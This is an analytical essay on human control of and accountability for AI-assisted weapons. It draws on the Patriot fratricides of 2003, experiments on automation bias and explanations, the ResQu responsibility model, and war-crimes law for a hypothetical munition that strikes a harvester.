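During an attack, a computer can produce a simple heat map in a fraction of a second, but there may be nobody to look at it. The munition's software could check the map instead, and hold fire if most of the supposed evidence lay outside the vehicle. That would protect the harvester on the muddy track, provided the method was faithful and the software could tell where the vehicle ended. An enemy might manipulate the heat map, though, which researchers have shown is possible. Shaya proposes a simpler safeguard for radar that involves no explanation.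 The system has data on its viewing angle to the vehicle, so it can refer the decision to an analyst when that angle is far from any in its reference images. A munition out of radio contact could break off the attack instead.

Afterwards, investigators again have time, and they have only one image to explain rather than every scene the munition might encounter. If they have that image and the exact version of the software, they can edit the image so the mud looks dry, run the recogniser again and see whether the score drops below the threshold. They can also check whether the manufacturer's training images had the same pattern. If so, someone could have found the fault earlier. If the munition destroyed itself without sending the image back, they can still test an identical copy on harvesters and mud, but they would be guessing at what the original image showed.

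## What operators understand in practice

Explaining a system's output helps an operator only if the operator has time to use the explanation. The US Army's Patriot air defence system classified targets by rules that engineers had programmed, so the Army could have told crews exactly what would trigger those rules. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries still shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 within two weeks, killing three airmen.

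A Patriot battery's radar tracks objects in the air. Its computer classifies each one as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or something else, and shows the crew a symbol for it. In semi-automatic mode the battery fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that its designers took the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system meant to fight off a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower down, where friendly aircraft also fly.

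### The Tornado

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. Early on 23 March, the Tornado was returning from a mission over Iraq and had just begun descending towards an air base in Kuwait. On the Patriot crew's screen it appeared as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions, coming straight at them. The battery sent an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, believing they were defending themselves.

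The computer recognised anti-radiation missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Programmers had based the criteria on the many such missiles that exist around the world, which made the criteria so broad that a jet descending to land could meet them. The inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. The crew knew the profile was meant to identify anti-radiation missiles, but presumably didn't know what else would fit it.

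Other safeguards failed too. Ground staff had checked the Tornado's encrypted IFF before the engines started, but there is no firm evidence that it answered any queries during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. The airmen did not know they needed to follow the procedures for flying without IFF. The battery could also have sent an unencrypted query, but nobody had loaded the codes. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributing factor, although an IFF set without power might not have answered that query either.

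The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. They therefore had a poor picture of other air traffic. They had learned in training to react fast, fire early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats, but not false alarms or Iraq's particular weapons. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

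The American investigation attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found no negligence by the crew, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British account is more useful, because the transponder fault explains why this aircraft was in danger but not why the crew had so little other information.

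If the screen had listed the computer's reasons, that the object was fast, was descending towards the crew and had not answered, all of them would have been true. A crew that knew IFF often failed and friendly jets descended through that airspace might have seen how weak those reasons were, but a crew that had learned to trust the system might have fired sooner.

The British inquiry made 12 recommendations, including research into how the Tornado's IFF could fail and closer coordination between the people who planned flights and those who ran operations. The commander who reviewed the inquiry also wanted every aircraft to test its IFF with a controller after take-off and to have a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure.

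### The F/A-18

After the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any battery fired. According to Hawley, they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. On 2 April the system reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, an error investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. The director meant them to prepare, but in automatic mode a launcher that is ready will fire. The interceptor's seeker picked up an F/A-18 instead of a missile, and the interceptor killed the jet's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

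The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that US Central Command gave a different account. One battery mistook the jet for a missile and told the command centre, which also recorded it as a missile. Seconds later, another battery, nearer the front, made the same mistake. The matching reports made everyone more confident, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Central Command's summary did not explain how so many people could have mistaken a plane for something much faster.

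Hawley's account explains that better, because in it the track on the screen was never the plane's. The two accounts also differ on whether anyone meant to fire, and the public record does not show which is right.

On either account, people misunderstood something fairly simple. If Hawley is right, the director did not know, or forgot under pressure, what "ready" would do. A warning on the screen that the launcher would fire at once might have helped, but an explanation of how the computer classified the track would not have. If Central Command is right, the operators treated matching reports as independent evidence when the same kind of equipment had produced them. Agreement between two munitions with the same recogniser would be equally weak evidence.

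### One error in 20,000, or nearly one in five

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. Of Patriot's eleven engagements, nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two, or nearly one in five, were wrong shootdowns of friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so only about one sortie in 20,000 ended in a wrong shootdown, but that rate is low partly because Patriot rarely fired.

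The crew needed something like the second figure because, as with the munition over farmland, it mattered how many of the system's warnings were false. Nobody could have known the exact number before the war, but planners could have seen that friendly flights would vastly outnumber missiles. If the system had misclassified just one sortie in 10,000, it would have produced about four false warnings alongside those for the nine real missiles, and almost a third of its warnings would have been wrong.

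The Board found that the encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It also found that largely automatic operation, with crews trained to trust the software, suited a heavy missile attack much better than a sky full of friendly aircraft. It recommended setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft and giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) reports that the Army had by then added satellite radio at battalion level and improved the classification software.

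More human control created a risk. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for anyone to ask. The rule did no harm only because Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

Hawley had warned about over-reliance on the automatic mode in a paper he drafted in 1992. By 2017 the Army was training crews on incidents like those of 2003 and teaching them to question the computer's classifications. But it had not made the courses much longer, and it still moved people to other jobs before they became proficient. Crews were still making the same kinds of mistakes when tests of new software departed from the planned scenario.

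### Too much trust, and too little

*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) catalogues 28 air defence systems and examines accidents involving four of them. It finds that automation has turned operators from controllers into supervisors. They have little to do for long periods, then must spot a rare mistake within seconds, with less practice and less understanding of how the computer reached its answer. Bode and Watts argue that this makes human control meaningless in some situations, and that states have quietly come to accept this loss of control.

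"Meaning-less Human Control", a 2021 study of air defence systems, proposes three conditions for meaningful control. Operators need a functional understanding of how the system picks targets, including its known weaknesses. They also need to understand the situation around them, and to be able to question the system's choices instead of over-trusting it. The Patriot crews that shot down friendly aircraft during the 2003 Iraq war fell short on all three.

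In at least one accident, though, the crew should have trusted the computer more. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly tracked the airliner climbing, but members of the crew reported it descending towards them like an attacker.

In two other cases, the main problem seems to have been isolation. The Buk launcher that destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people, was apparently working without the radar and command vehicles that normally support it. The Iranian crew that shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran in 2020, killing 176, had about ten seconds to interpret their radar and could not reach their superiors. Bode and Watts think the Iranian system was probably in manual mode. These two cases are good evidence that operators need to understand the situation,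 but weaker evidence that automation has made human control meaningless. Studying disasters also cannot show how often a supervisor noticed a mistake and stopped it.

A more recent case looks very like the Tornado case. In December 2024 the US cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and nearly hit another. Both airmen in the downed jet ejected and survived. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new shift had just taken over and did not know that the ship's IFF system had malfunctioned, so the returning jets looked like unknown contacts. Other data should have shown that the jets were friendly. According to Task & Purpose, investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". Janes reports that the Navy also blamed too little joint training and a lack of "forceful backup" aboard the ship, meaning that people did not challenge the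 mistake firmly enough.

The new shift needed someone to tell them that the equipment was broken, or a screen that made it obvious, rather than an explanation of an algorithm.

### Displays that give reasons

Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory have tried to work out what a screen should show. They distinguish three levels of information about an automated agent: what it is doing or plans to do, why, and what it predicts will happen, including how uncertain that prediction is. For the munition over farmland, the first level might be "diving on the vehicle by the barn". The second might add that the vehicle has tracks and a long gun. The third might add that one in twenty such matches is false, and that the munition will strike in 40 seconds, when a bus will be 200 metres from the barn.

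Mercado, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested these levels in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. About 30 people directed a group of simulated unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended a first-choice plan and a second-choice plan, and the participant chose between them. Everyone did eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of every eight, the agent's first choice was wrong because it lacked information, such as the commander's intent.

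Participants chose better as the display showed them more of the agent's reasoning and projections, and they did not take longer or report a heavier workload. This is probably the best experimental evidence for showing operators a system's reasons. But the participants had been given information the agent lacked, so seeing its reasons let them spot what it had left out. The Patriot crew lacked this advantage because almost all their information about the Tornado came from the system they were supposed to check.

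More information can also make operators' decisions worse. In another of the laboratory's experiments, by Wright, Chen and colleagues, people guided a simulated convoy while an agent suggested changes of route. Participants who saw the agent's reasons accepted fewer bad suggestions, but when the researchers added a detail that was hard to interpret, people went back to accepting them. Puscas (2022) similarly warns in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* that dashboards displaying an AI system's reasoning may help operators calibrate their trust, but also give them one more complicated thing to interpret, which can weaken control.

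### Explanations that persuade

Outside the military, researchers have run many experiments to test whether people make better decisions with an AI system when it explains itself. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) had about 1,600 online workers judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answer questions from a law school admission test. They chose tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as people. The AI's advice improved people's decisions, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

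This is worrying for weapons, since an operator's main job is to catch the wrong answers. It also fits the findings of *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better. Explanations from the AI made no clear difference.

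Explanations seem to work when they make the AI's answer easier to check. In five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), 731 people had to solve mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made a wrong answer easy to spot. When checking the explanation took as much work as solving the maze, people did not check it. A heat map over a blurred vehicle is probably closer to this case, because the operator still has to interpret it. A close-up from a second camera is more like an explanation that makes errors easy to spot.

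Another approach is to make people think before they see the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had 199 people choose healthier substitutes for ingredients in meals. Some had to decide for themselves before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but people liked them least. An army could get a similar effect by having an operator name the vehicle in the video before the recogniser's label appears. That would take several seconds and annoy the operator, but the extra time and effort may be what reduces over-reliance.

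Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. They conclude that explanations that are too technical or too simple can strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced people. Bode and Watts note that the Patriot officer who decided to fire on the Tornado was a 22-year-old lieutenant just out of training.

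### Does knowing about AI help?

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, a task fairly close to air defence. Participants first answered alone. Some then received advice, described as coming from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could change their answer. The researchers also varied how competent they said the adviser was.

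People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. The study measured what people already knew and did not assign anyone to a course, so it does not show that a short course on AI would leave operators worse off than no course. People who pick up a little knowledge of AI may already be enthusiastic about it, which could explain their bias.

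People trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. Qazi and colleagues (2025) randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan into two groups. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, which covered the need to check its advice. Both groups diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model, which they were free to ignore. For one group, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. That group scored 73%, while the group with sound advice scored 85%.

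The study had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the training may still have helped. But it does show that professionals still over-rely a lot after general warnings, even in their own field. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* draws a similar lesson from aviation, where the design of cockpit systems contributes to automation bias even in highly trained pilots.

### Measuring a person's share

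Governments often promise that a human will decide before an AI-assisted weapon fires. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) presents a way to calculate how much causal influence that decision has on what the system does. Causal influence is different from blame.

Their measure uses entropy, which is a way of quantifying uncertainty. For an event that happens with probability p, the entropy in bits is

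H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

It is 1 when the event is as likely as not, and 0 when the outcome is certain. Let Y be the machine's label for an object and X the operator's decision to attack it or not. The operator's share is

H(X|Y) / H(X).

The denominator is how uncertain the operator's decision is to someone who has not seen the label, and the numerator is how uncertain it remains, on average, once they have. The share is 0 if the label is always enough to predict the decision, and 1 if it gives no information about the decision.

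Suppose the farmland munition needs an operator's approval for every strike. Its recogniser labels 100 of 1,000 vehicles as tanks. The operator approves strikes on 99 of those, refuses one, and never attacks a vehicle that the recogniser labels as civilian.

- The operator attacks 99 vehicles in 1,000, so p is 0.099 and H(X) is about 0.466 bits.
- For a vehicle labelled as a tank, the chance of approval is 0.99, which gives an entropy of about 0.081 bits.
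- For a vehicle labelled as civilian, the operator's decision is certain, so the entropy is 0.
- A tenth of the vehicles have the tank label, so H(X|Y) is 0.1 × 0.081, or about 0.008 bits.
- The operator's share is 0.008 divided by 0.466, or about 1.7%.

The operator formally made every decision but contributed almost nothing to the pattern of attacks. If the operator had refused 20 of the 100 strikes, their share of the contribution would have risen only to about 18%.

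An operator with a tiny share isn't necessarily lazy, because a sensible person mostly defers to a machine that is much better at the task. Suppose tanks and civilian vehicles are equally common, both kinds of mistake are equally bad, and the operator and the recogniser rely on unrelated clues. Working alone, the recogniser would be right 93% of the time and the operator 69%. In the model, an ideal operator who knows these figures overrides only about one label in 530 and has a share of about 2%.

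Douer and Meyer conclude that policies of keeping a human in the loop are a misleading guide to design. In their model, a rational operator would make the same decision whether a strike needs the operator's approval or goes ahead unless the operator stops it. But real operators are likely to find it easier to do nothing. The model also leaves out time pressure, and assumes that conditions stay stable and that the operator knows how good the machine is. In the pair's later laboratory experiments, the model predicted people's actual share fairly well, except that people who were poor at the task relied too little on a much better system.

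A low share is a useful warning, but a high share doesn't show good control. An operator who ignored the recogniser and tossed a coin for every vehicle would have a share of 100%. And even a share of 1.7% seems worth having if the one strike that the operator refused in the example was against a harvester with a farmer in it.

In the model, a sensible operator's share rises if they can better tell tanks from harvesters by some independent means, which suggests how to make operators more useful. An explanation of the recogniser's score mostly repeats the machine's own evidence. A second sensor, a recent report from a scout or the bus timetable adds information the recogniser does not have. Participants in Mercado's experiment had information of this kind.

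### From the laboratory to the battery

Most of these experiments are very unlike combat. A participant judging beer reviews loses very little by wrongly rejecting the AI's advice. The Patriot crew thought a missile was about to hit them. Under such a threat, people probably lean towards firing, whatever uncertainty the screen shows.

Another difference is how often the machine is wrong. In Mercado's experiment the agent's first choice was wrong in three missions out of eight, so participants had reason to stay alert. An operator might supervise a weapon for weeks without seeing it make a mistake. Hawley recalls that the Patriot commander Major General Michael Vane described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". An hour-long experiment cannot reproduce that. For both reasons, laboratory results probably understate how much operators will over-trust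 a reliable weapon.

Soldiers have more training and much more at stake than the online workers in the experiments, and experienced crews may notice things a novice would miss, so novices' error rates should not be taken as crews' error rates. The finding that best carries over to crews is that people check a machine poorly when they have no independent information, because it appears in both the accidents and the experiments.

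The evidence supports interfaces that make a few facts hard to miss: what mode the weapon is in, what it will do next if nobody acts, and which of its sensors or links have failed. There is much weaker evidence for showing operators why a recogniser gave a particular score. Designers also need to test screens with real crews early enough to change them. *Machine Failing*, a 2024 article on software and military accidents, argues that when operators give feedback only in the final tests, the interface is often confusing and accidents are more likely. Hawley makes the same complaint about how the Pentagon buys weapons.

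Hawley recommends long hands-on training with difficult cases, so that crews learn when to trust the system and when to check it. Those cases should include false alarms. An army could also add simulated false alarms to quiet shifts, as airport security services add images of weapons to X-rays of bags, provided that no real weapon could fire. Crews would then see mistakes often enough to keep looking for them.

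Time may be the easiest of the three to improve for a weapon like the farmland munition. An air defence crew has to act before the incoming missile arrives, and no interface can extend that deadline. The operator of a munition that circles over fields looking for tanks faces no incoming missile. If that operator has only two seconds to stop a strike, it is usually because the designers chose to have the munition start its dive before the operator is consulted. They could have it circle once more so that the operator can see the vehicle from the other side. Some tanks would get away, and an operator whose own troops were under fire might not be willing to wait.

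## Who can be held to account after an unlawful strike

Suppose the farmland munition dives on a harvester at dusk and kills the driver. The villagers want someone to answer for it, and hearing that the operator had two seconds to step in won't satisfy them. A criminal court would mainly consider what each person involved knew and intended, a test that is hard to apply when nobody fully understood the weapon. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, notes that nobody had yet stood trial for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or an AI targeting system. No such trial seems to have begun since, so any account of how judges would decide one is partly guesswork.

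### What a prosecutor has to prove

The Rome Statute's *General Principles of Criminal Law* bind the International Criminal Court, which tries war crimes such as intentionally directing an attack against civilians. Under Article 30, the accused must normally have acted with intent and knowledge. People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The word "will" matters because a commander who thinks a strike might kill a farmer does not obviously think that it will.

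Article 32 makes a mistake of fact a defence if it means that the accused lacked the required intent or knowledge. A gunner who honestly mistakes a harvester for a tank has therefore not committed this crime, even if the mistake was careless. *The conduct of hostilities, attack effects and criminal accountability* adds that the test is the attacker's judgement in the circumstances at the time. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of devastating northern Norway without military need, because he had honestly but wrongly believed that Soviet troops were about to pursue him. The tribunal convicted him on other charges.

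### A commander who knew about the low sun

Suppose the commander had read the test report, knew that low sun makes the recogniser mistake harvesters for tanks, and launched at dusk in order to kill the farmers. The commander is then guilty and the munition was only the instrument, but the motive is hard to prove. SIPRI (2022), the Stockholm peace research institute, warns that an autonomous weapon might help its users hide their intent. The commander can blame the recogniser, whereas a gunner who shoots at a harvester in plain view would struggle to explain it as a mistake.

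A commander who did not want to kill farmers can also be guilty if their deaths were practically certain. That might be so if a scout had reported that the tanks had left and only harvesters remained, and the recogniser nearly always attacked harvesters at that hour.

More often the commander would know only of a risk. Common-law countries call it recklessness to take an unjustified risk that one has foreseen, such as by launching anyway when an observer could have checked the target first. Many continental systems have a similar idea, *dolus eventualis*, which generally also requires that the person accepted the bad outcome or was indifferent to it. A commander who sincerely hoped the fields would be empty might be reckless without having accepted the driver's death.

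Whether recklessness is enough for a war crime depends on which treaty applies. The First Additional Protocol covers unlawful attacks that people make "wilfully" and that kill or injure civilians. The ICRC's commentary and the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia both take "wilfully" to include recklessness. Many scholars think Article 30 of the Rome Statute excludes recklessness, though SIPRI reports a continuing debate about whether *dolus eventualis* might be enough. The same launch at dusk could therefore be a war crime under the Protocol but not at the International Criminal Court.

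The Asser Institute's *New publication*, a notice of an article Bo published in 2021, reports that even the looser standard, *dolus eventualis*, could be insufficient to hold people to account in most cases where people and machines select targets together, because autonomy changes the conditions in which people think and decide.

Criminal law also treats each attack separately. The general who approves sixty launches can be almost sure that at least one will hit the wrong thing. That comes close to being aware that a wrong strike will occur in the ordinary course of events. But the risk in each launch is small, and the general meant each one to hit a tank. A prosecutor would probably have to argue that the whole programme was a single attack, and judges would be unlikely to agree.

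### A commander who never read the annex

Suppose instead that the finding about low sun was in an annex that the commander never opened. The commander should have known about it but did not. This is negligence, which is not enough for the crime of attacking civilians under either the Protocol or the Rome Statute. The commander may well have broken the duty to take precautions, but that failure is not itself a war crime. A prosecutor could at most use it as one piece of evidence that the commander meant to hit civilians.

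Armies can punish negligence in other ways. In 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people, after its crew mistook the hospital for another building. The US military disciplined 16 people but charged nobody with a crime, because it found that none of them had known they were attacking a hospital. A commander who ignored the annex might be treated similarly, although some states criminalise certain negligent war crimes under their own law.

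Article 28 goes further, because it covers military commanders who "should have known" that forces under their control were committing crimes. But it still requires those forces to have committed a crime. If a lieutenant deliberately sent the munition against farmers, and the colonel should have known but failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it, the colonel could be guilty. If everyone honestly expected the munition to hit tanks, the lieutenant committed no crime, so the colonel is not liable under Article 28, even if the colonel should have understood the weapon better.

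Some lawyers suggest treating the munition itself as the subordinate, but that seems wrong because a munition cannot form the intent that would make its act a crime. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) considers the argument that a commander who knows a system's documented capabilities "should have known" what it would do. It finds that the wording of Article 28 allows this argument, but that the Yugoslavia tribunal's case against the Bosnian Croat general Tihomir Blaškić does not support it. Civilian superiors, such as ministers, are even harder to convict because they must have known of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

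### A fault that nobody had found

If thorough testing never revealed the fault, nobody could have foreseen it, so nobody is criminally responsible. Kevin Jon Heller, the legal scholar whom Bo is answering, thinks this is not new, because a soldier also commits no crime if he honestly mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank or if his normally reliable missile malfunctions. He argues that the accountability gap matters only if autonomous weapons widen it, and he expects them to misidentify fewer targets than people do.

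Bo replies that lawyers should not accept the existing gap as inevitable, and that a meaningful comparison may be impossible without statistics on human targeting errors. Heller seems right about a single accident. But every munition with the same software can repeat the recogniser's mistake, whereas other soldiers don't usually repeat one soldier's mistake. Also, once a munition has dived on a caravan beside some straw bales, the army knows about the fault, so the next commander to launch one near caravans can no longer say that nobody could have known.

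Governments disagree about how firmly to require individual accountability. On 2 September 2026 the expert group in Geneva discussed a draft paragraph under which states "must ensure" it. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate accepted that individuals are criminally responsible for international crimes, but said it was "not fully settled" how to apply this when a weapon identifies, selects and engages a target without human intervention, including which individual is responsible and on what factual basis. Türkiye asked for "should ensure" and said it could accept "must uphold". The chair answered that the draft included terms such as traceability and predictability because of this difficulty.

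Türkiye's description is fair for a commander who took a known risk or never opened the annex. It is less convincing for one who knew the munition would hit farmers, because existing law clearly covers that person. Using a softer verb would not settle the harder cases either.

### When the state has to answer

A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. Under articles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible when conduct that counts as its own, such as that of its soldiers, breaches one of its international obligations. It must then make full reparation for the injury. Convicting an officer does not release the state from responsibility, since the Rome Statute expressly leaves state responsibility unaffected, and *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* describes individual and state responsibility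 as complementary.

The case of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 shows the advantage of this route. In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for destroying the aircraft without deciding exactly who had fired the missile, because Russia was answerable for the separatists' actions as well as those of its own agents. The launcher was not autonomous and the ruling rested on human rights law, but the same reasoning would help the harvester driver's family.

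The general rules on state responsibility do not require fault, but a particular rule of war may. If the commander knew about the low sun and launched over working fields anyway, the state probably carried out an indiscriminate attack. If the commander never read the annex, the state probably failed to take feasible precautions and may also have failed to review the weapon properly. If nobody could have known, there may be no breach. Proportionality concerns expected harm, and lawyers disagree about whether an honest mistake violates the rule against making civilians the object of attack. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has therefore proposed "war torts", under which states would pay for civilian harm from lawful as well as unlawful acts.

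Someone also has to bring the claim, and under the general rules that is usually another state. A failure to review a weapon seldom injures another state by itself, so states rarely complain about it. If a government's munition killed a farmer in its own country during a civil war, other governments might have little reason to take up the case.

### When ignorance is useful

Guilt depends on what people actually knew, so an officer who suspects that an annex of test results shows problems with a weapon has a reason not to read it. An army that tests less will also have fewer such results on record. However, judges may infer knowledge from the circumstances, and an email asking testers not to send results from tests in low sun would be damning. Many national courts treat deliberately avoiding the truth as equivalent to knowing it. The Rome Statute does not specify whether the International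 Criminal Court may do the same.

If the recogniser is opaque, the defence can also argue that an unknown fault caused the strike, even if the commander knew about low sun. Bo expects courts to test causation by what the developer and the user could foresee, and warns that a "black box" may make this impossible. Bo may be too pessimistic if investigators have the camera image and can rerun the software on edited copies. Without the image, the defence's argument would be much harder to rebut.

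Good documentation can remove some excuses. SIPRI reports a suggestion that the limits legal reviewers set on a weapon should go into its manual, so that a launch outside those limits is evidence of what the user knew. If the manual forbids launches in low sun and the commander signed for the training, it no longer matters much that the commander never opened the annex. The warning has to be specific, though, because a manual that warns against everything mostly protects the manufacturer.

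Prosecutors would struggle to convict the weapon's makers of a war crime. Under the Rome Statute, people who help with a crime are guilty only if they acted "for the purpose of facilitating" it. An engineer who hid the low-sun results to save a contract had a different purpose. A prosecutor might be able to charge the engineer under national fraud or manslaughter laws, but would first have to find out which of several development teams hid the results.

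### The operator as a crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, and this person similarly shields the system and its makers from blame. Bo cites Elish's work on aviation, where responsibility stayed with the pilot even as automation took over more of the flying.

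Something similar happened in 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, although it had chosen to disable emergency braking whenever the computer was driving. The safety driver, who had been looking away from the road, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. In 2023 an Iranian court passed sentences over the shooting down of a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, giving the heaviest to the commander of the missile crew. Victims' families accused the court of shielding more senior people.

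The operator with two seconds to stop the munition could easily be blamed for a failure they had little control over. It is unclear whether failing to stop an unlawful strike is a war crime, because the states that negotiated the Rome Statute could not agree on a general rule about omissions. The Asser Institute gives the example of a weapon that is set to attack tanks but attacks a bus full of civilians. Bo expects cases to focus more on omissions as people's role shrinks to supervision. Holding an operator responsible for an omission would be reasonable if they watched the harvester for a full minute and did nothing, but not if they had only two seconds. Bo cites Jonathan Kwik's term "forced errors" for human mistakes that the rest of the system made inevitable.

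Formal approval can also involve very little review. Bo quotes a report by +972 Magazine in which a source said that Israeli personnel often spent about 20 seconds on a target marked by the Lavender system before authorising a bombing. A prosecutor who charged only the person who gave that approval would miss whoever decided how quickly targets should be approved.

Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. This is not quite right as a description of the law, since a commander who knowingly sends a munition against farmers is guilty even if nobody can call it back. But it is a good reason not to blame an operator who had only two seconds to act.

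### What an investigator needs

An investigator has to reconstruct what the munition did and also what people knew when they launched it.

| Record | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Camera images and other sensor data | What was in view when the munition attacked |
| Software version and attack threshold | Whether an identical copy gives the same score |
| Mission settings | Where, when and against what the commander allowed it to strike |
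| Orders, messages and training records | What each person knew and was trying to do |
| Test reports and legal review | Which faults the army had found, and which it never looked for |
| Records of earlier strikes | Whether mistakes had already become common |

A weapon's test records can decide a case. In 2011 the Yugoslavia tribunal convicted the Croatian general Ante Gotovina, partly because shells had landed more than 200 metres from any military target, from which the judges inferred that his forces had aimed at civilian areas. In 2012 the appeal judges rejected the 200-metre standard because the evidence did not support it, and acquitted him by three votes to two. A prosecutor might similarly argue that a munition had hit far more harvesters than its tested error rate could explain, but that argument would also fail without sound tests.

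Britain and the United States have both suggested that autonomous weapons could make investigations easier by recording more. That is plausible for a weapon that returns to base, but a munition that explodes out of radio contact may leave no images at all. Engineers could give it a hardened recorder like an airliner's, or have it transmit a last image whenever it has a link. However, a recorder adds weight and might let the enemy recover the software. Encryption would reduce that danger but would also prevent lawyers for a victim's family from reading the data.

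Most of the evidence outside the munition may survive the explosion. The launch computer can keep the mission settings and software version, and the orders, training records and test reports are kept elsewhere. Those documents are usually the best evidence of what people knew, so secrecy may hinder a criminal trial more than the loss of the munition does.

States do not have to publish their legal reviews, and they have wide discretion over how to investigate their own forces. SIPRI reports complaints that internal investigators favour military sources over civilian ones and too often call harm an accident. Outside investigators depend on the state's cooperation unless they act under a binding decision of the UN Security Council. A manufacturer may also refuse to release source code or training images by claiming they are trade secrets. An army that plans ahead can require access in the purchase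 contract.

### Libya, 2020

The best-known report of an autonomous attack shows how little outsiders may be able to establish. In March 2021 the UN Panel of Experts on Libya described how the Tripoli government's forces drove back Khalifa Haftar's in 2020. It wrote that drones and autonomous weapons "such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down" convoys and retreating fighters. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge. The panel said the autonomous weapons had been programmed to attack without a data link to an operator.

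News outlets reported that a drone might have killed people on its own for the first time, but the panel had not said that. It did not describe a particular Kargu-2 strike, name anyone killed in one, or explain how it knew what mode the drones were in. It published photographs of wreckage, but a person can also direct a Kargu-2, and wreckage alone does not show whether a person or the drone chose the target. The manufacturer, STM, later said that the drone could not attack unless an operator pressed a button.

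The panel's main job was to monitor an arms embargo, and for that it only needed to show that the drone was in Libya. A war crimes prosecutor would have needed the mission settings and the orders, which were presumably held by whoever launched the drones.

### Zaporizhzhia, 2026

Investigators know much more about the Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) reports that Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators examined its wreckage and that of other drones of the same type. The drone had no antenna, which suggests that nobody could have steered it in its last moments. This is better evidence of autonomy than anything the panel published about the Kargu-2. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, cited by The Insider, called the strike the first documented case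 in which a Russian drone with an autonomous system killed civilians. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, expressed deep concern, according to OECD's *UN Raises Alarm Over AI-Powered Lethal Drones Causing Civilian Deaths in Ukraine* (2026).

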